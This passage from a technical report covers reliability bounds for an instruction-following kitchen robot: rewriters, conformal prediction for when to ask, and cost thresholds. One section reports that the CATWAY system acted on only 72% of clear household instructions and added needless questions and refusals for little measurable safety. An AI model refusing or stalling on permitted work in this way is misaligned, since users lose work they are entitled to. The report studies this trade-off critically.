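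An accident-free record can also guide how quickly a company expands. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) starts with the probability that a system has no dangerous design fault. If that probability is 90%, then after any period without an accident, the chance of avoiding one for five times as much further operation is at least about 94%. With a fixed number of vehicles, two accident-free months therefore support another ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, operation accumulates faster, so one accident-free year supports only the next 1.45 years instead of five. With an initial probability of 50%, an accident-free year supports only about ten more weeks for a fixed fleet.

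The kitchen robot's developers could use this reasoning for a simple burner cut-off, which might plausibly have no faults, but not for misunderstood requests, because a current VLA almost certainly misunderstands some.

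## Rewriting, refusing or asking before the robot acts

The bounds so far are for policies that receive each request as the user worded it. Developers can also put a program between the user and the policy. The program might rewrite each request in words the policy handles well, or decide that the robot should ask a question or refuse. Unlike retraining on paraphrases, adding such a program leaves the policy unchanged, but it changes what developers have to test.

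### Rewriting rules from scored phrasings

Watts and Cui used their evidence about wording to write rules for phrasing instructions to π0. They scored 5,453 pairs of a task and a phrasing. For eight tasks they could simulate, the score was the success rate over 36 trials. For about 200 others they had only recordings of expert demonstrations, so they measured how far π0's gripper commands differed from the expert's. This measure is a rough substitute for the success rate, and its correlation with success was 0.54 where they could check it. A language model then condensed the scores into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish", or changing "onto" to "on".

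One model uses an image of the scene to write notes on the request. A second model receives the request, the notes and the rules, but not the image, and writes the new sentence. This happens once per request, before the robot moves, and takes about 4 to 20 seconds.

On twelve tasks that had contributed no evidence, the best of three kinds of rulebook raised success by a relative 16% to 27%. But with people's own phrasings, success rose only from 23% to about 28%, so the robot still failed in 72% of trials. Rewriting can also lower success. When the rewriting models had a generic instruction instead of the rules, success on the standard instructions fell from 36.1% to 30.5%, although this comparison covers only twelve sentences.

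The method did better on π0.5. New rules cut the failure rate from 6.4% to 2.2% on tasks from its fine-tuning but made no difference on other tasks. Much of the gain came from changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove", which added 45 points to the success rate on about nine of the 200 test phrasings. These rules only had to help on average. When Watts and Cui required every rule to hold across all tasks, the resulting rulebook brought no improvement.

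### Testing the rewriter and the policy together

A rewriting rule that helps on average can still change what the user asked for. If someone tells the kitchen robot to "switch on the back burner" and the rewriter changes "burner" to "stove", the instruction the policy receives no longer specifies which burner to use.

Suppose the kitchen robot's rewriter may produce only 20 sentences, one for each task. The policy then faces no variety in wording at all. The developers test each sentence 15 times, see no failures and calculate a bound of 1%. But if the rewriter picks the wrong sentence for 3% of requests, users will see a failure rate of about 3% or more. In general,

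failure rate ≤ share of requests the rewriter changes + share it rewrites correctly but the policy fails on.

The simplest remedy is to run 300 random requests, in users' own words, through the rewriter and the policy together. The Clopper-Pearson bound then covers the whole system, but only as long as the rewriter doesn't change. This condition is easy to overlook when the rewriter runs on another company's servers. One of Watts and Cui's rewriting models was available under a name that always refers to the latest version, so it could change without the robot's developers doing anything.

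Testing the two parts separately gives a slightly looser bound, but it also lets people check rewrites without running a robot. If they read 3,000 rewrites and find none that changes the task, and the policy completes its 300 trials without a failure, the total failure rate is at most about 1.3%, with half of the 5% error probability given to each part. If the robot is later sold to people who speak differently, the developers need to repeat only the reading, as long as the mix of tasks and scenes stays the same.

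The readers need a criterion for judging rewrites. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026), a study of language models, requires a rewrite to keep every entity, quantity and relation without adding, dropping or weakening any constraint. *One Word, Different Action* (2026) separates invariance, where the robot's decision stays the same when the meaning does, from sensitivity, where the decision changes when the task does. Test requests should also include some that differ by one important word, because a rewriter that turned every request into "put the carrot on the plate" would be perfectly invariant but not sensitive to changes in the task.

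A rewriter can also correct the robot after it has started. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to monitor a simulated robot and replace its instruction if the robot was doing the wrong task. A new instruction alone rarely worked. One policy that received the correct task after three action chunks completed it only 7% of the time, because it had never learned to start from the middle of another task. When the robot first retraced its movements with the gripper open, it completed 91% to 100% of misheard or changed requests. The vision-language model always had the true request, so these tests don't show that it could detect a mishearing by itself.

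### Conformal prediction on nine requests

Some requests can't be safely rewritten because it's unclear which task the user means, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask. Language models tend to be overconfident, but conformal prediction can turn their confidence scores into a rule with a known error rate.

Suppose a language model lists four things the user might want, adds "none of these", and gives each option a probability. The kitchen robot's developers collect nine requests for which they know the right option. The score of each request is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. In this invented case, the nine scores in order are

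0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.70, 0.85.

The developers allow the right option to be missing for at most 20% of requests. With N calibration requests and a permitted error ε, the threshold is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. For each new request, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. The robot acts if exactly one option remains and asks otherwise.

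For "put the carrot on the plate", the model might give 0.94 to the obvious option, so the robot acts. For "put the veggie on the dish", it might give 0.50 to the carrot and 0.38 to a pepper. Both stay in the set, so the robot asks which one the user means.

If the new request comes from the same distribution as the nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The set omits the right option only if that score is one of the two highest, which happens 20% of the time. The promise holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, because a worse model only produces larger sets and more questions.

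A lower error limit requires more calibration requests. With only nine, a 5% limit would require a tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. The minimum is 19 requests for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.

The 20% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. One in 20 sets of nine requests will give a threshold that keeps the right option for less than 57% of future requests. To guard against an unlucky set, developers can use more requests and aim for a higher rate than they need. With 400 requests, aiming to keep the right option about 89% of the time ensures that 99% of calibration sets give a threshold that keeps it at least 85% of the time.

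### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, brought this method to robots that follow instructions and called their system KnowNo. They calibrated it on 400 examples. In one test, a robot in an office kitchen received requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. The target was a correct plan in 85% of cases:

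| Method | Correct plan | Completed task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Uncalibrated sets | 87% | 75% | 81% |

KnowNo met its target and asked for help less often than the uncalibrated method, but it still asked for help with two in three requests, many of which were deliberately ambiguous. Its guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the arm can carry it out, but the robot completed tasks 11 percentage points less often than it planned them correctly. The guarantee also assumes that the text description given to the model includes the relevant objects and that the person answers correctly.

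When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the model tended to favour options D and E. The plan was still correct 87% of the time, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases. Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025), for example, fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller sets of options.

### A steering policy that can decline

Conformal prediction can also be used to decide whether to let a rewriter intervene. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, trained a small vision-language model to steer π0.5 by giving it a new short instruction every few movements. For each task, they generated 16 variations of a series of instructions, ran them on the robot and trained the steering model on the best.

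Steering lowered success on some tasks, so the researchers added a component that looks at the first image and the request and predicts how much steering will help. The system steers only if the prediction exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the policy receives the original request. They set the threshold above 90% of the predictions for calibration cases in which steering had done harm. If new cases resemble the calibration cases, the system should steer in at most 10% of the cases where steering is harmful.

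They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials, 50 for each of 200 combinations of task, scene and wording, and in 30 trials per condition on a physical arm:

| Share of cases in which the system steered | Simulation, before calibration | Simulation, after | Physical arm, before | Physical arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering harmful | 38.9% | 9.3% | 61.1% | 2.2% |
| Steering helpful | 70.2% | 67.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

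The calibrated system gave up very little useful steering, but the effect on overall success was smaller than these figures suggest. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 70.9% of trials when the system always steered, 75.0% with the uncalibrated predictions and 76.0% after calibration. The 10% limit applies only to harm from steering, and the robot still failed in about a quarter of trials.

The physical result also rests on less evidence than it seems to. The percentages imply 360 trials, of which 90 were harmful cases, and those 90 make up only three conditions of 30 trials each. The 2.2% is therefore weak evidence about a fourth condition where steering does harm. Jeong and colleagues restrict the guarantee to changes in scene and wording like those used for calibration.

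### Right on average, wrong for some wordings

Even when the calibration requests are representative, the guarantee holds on average, not for each wording. Suppose 20% of requests to the kitchen robot use nicknames. If the robot's set includes the right option for only half of those requests but for all the others, it still includes the right option for 90% of requests overall.

In two robot studies, the system failed to flag some unclear requests. In *DROM* (2026), the system produced a set with only one skill for 20% of requests that needed several, so it wrongly treated them as clear. In *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025), the system resolved 35 of 60 ambiguous requests, flagged 16 as uncertain, and got the other nine wrong without flagging them.

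Rewording can also make a request less like those in the calibration set. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rewording on six-option multiple-choice questions. They calibrated several methods on the original questions, aiming to include the right answer 90% of the time, then tested them on reworded ones. One method, which averages a language model's raw probabilities over several paraphrases, included the right answer only 85% to 88% of the time on five benchmarks. Some methods that used a single wording stayed closer to 90%.

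Their own method writes paraphrases of each question and feeds each one to the language model. A small trained network uses the model's internal signals to estimate the probability of every answer, and the resulting scores are averaged across paraphrases. The method's answer sets included the right answer in 92% to 96% of cases on the same benchmarks and were usually smaller. Most of the reduction in size came from the trained network, while averaging over paraphrases mainly made the sets more stable. With raw probabilities, rewording 100 questions added or removed about 36 options in total, compared with 17 for the full method.

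The guarantee for reworded questions requires that paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same distribution of sentences as paraphrasing the original. This is a strong condition for a robot's users, because paraphrases of "carrot, plate" might well stay shorter and vaguer than paraphrases of "put the carrot on the plate". Xin and colleagues didn't test robots, and their main method needs labelled examples and access to the language model's internals.

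### Thresholds that fail on new data

Conformal prediction limits how often the right option is missing from the set. Developers may care more about how often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, bounds that rate directly. A model states its confidence with each answer, and the system passes the question to a person if the confidence is below a threshold. For each candidate threshold, Shen counts the errors among the answers at or above it and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound, splitting the allowed 5% chance of a wrong bound across the thresholds. The system then uses the lowest threshold whose bound is acceptable.

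Shen tested eleven models on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with 200 calibration questions for each. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had an acceptable threshold at a permitted error rate of 20%, and none did at 10%. The strongest model could answer almost all the science questions but only 44% of TruthfulQA.

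Shen then applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the permitted 20% error rate, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. In the worst case, about half of the answers the system let through were wrong. The models' confidence hardly reflected the greater difficulty of these questions, with a median between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets. Rescaling the confidence for the new questions helped one model a great deal but did not help another at all, because that model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

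A threshold set on volunteers' requests for the kitchen robot could fail in the same way with customers. The corrections for a change in users apply here too, but a fresh calibration sample from customers is safer.

### The cost of asking

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sets the threshold for asking by assigning a penalty to each mistake: 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction, 20 for acting on an unsafe one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous. The average penalty is then 5(1 − p) for acting and p for asking, so acting is better when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the instruction is instead either clear or unsafe, the threshold rises to 18/19, or about 95%. This calculation includes a penalty of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction, because the user may insist on it.

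Suppose 1,000 requests to the kitchen robot include 40 ambiguous ones, and its estimates of p are accurate. The results might be:

| When the robot asks | Ambiguous requests it acts on | Needless questions | Cost if a wrong action counts 5 | Cost if it counts 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| p below 50% | 20 | 10 | 110 | 410 |
| p below 83% | 10 | 40 | 90 | 240 |
| p below 95% | 4 | 100 | 120 | 180 |
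| Always | 0 | 960 | 960 | 960 |

Raising the threshold from 83% to 95% prevents six wrong actions but adds 60 needless questions. The extra questions are justified for tasks involving burners, but not for those involving carrots. The developers' earlier scoring rule counted needless questions and wrong actions equally as failures, which would favour the 50% threshold. They should therefore count the two separately, and can set a different threshold for each task.

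Derner tested the approach on written instructions, without a moving robot, using three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The system combines ten sampled answers with ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. It acted on none of 142 unsafe instructions, even when a scripted user insisted. But it acted on only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for a plain prompt, and it asked a question in response to 29% of all household instructions, compared with 23% for the plain prompt.

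Those extra questions and refusals added little measurable safety, because the plain prompt acted on an unsafe instruction only once in 852 decisions. The average cost per household instruction still fell from 0.83 to 0.28, almost entirely because other kinds of mistakes became less common. In two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, a rule modelled on KnowNo did about as well. For each of the six model versions, 142 unsafe instructions without a failure give an upper bound of 2.1% on the failure rate, which is far too high for a robot that can start a fire.

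Questions also affect how developers should state a bound. Suppose the kitchen robot receives 300 random requests, asks about 87 and acts correctly on the other 213. Its rate of wrong actions is at most 1.0% of all requests, or 1.4% of the requests it acts on without asking. A robot that asked about all 300 would have the same 1.0% bound, so buyers need to see how often the robot asks as well as the bound.
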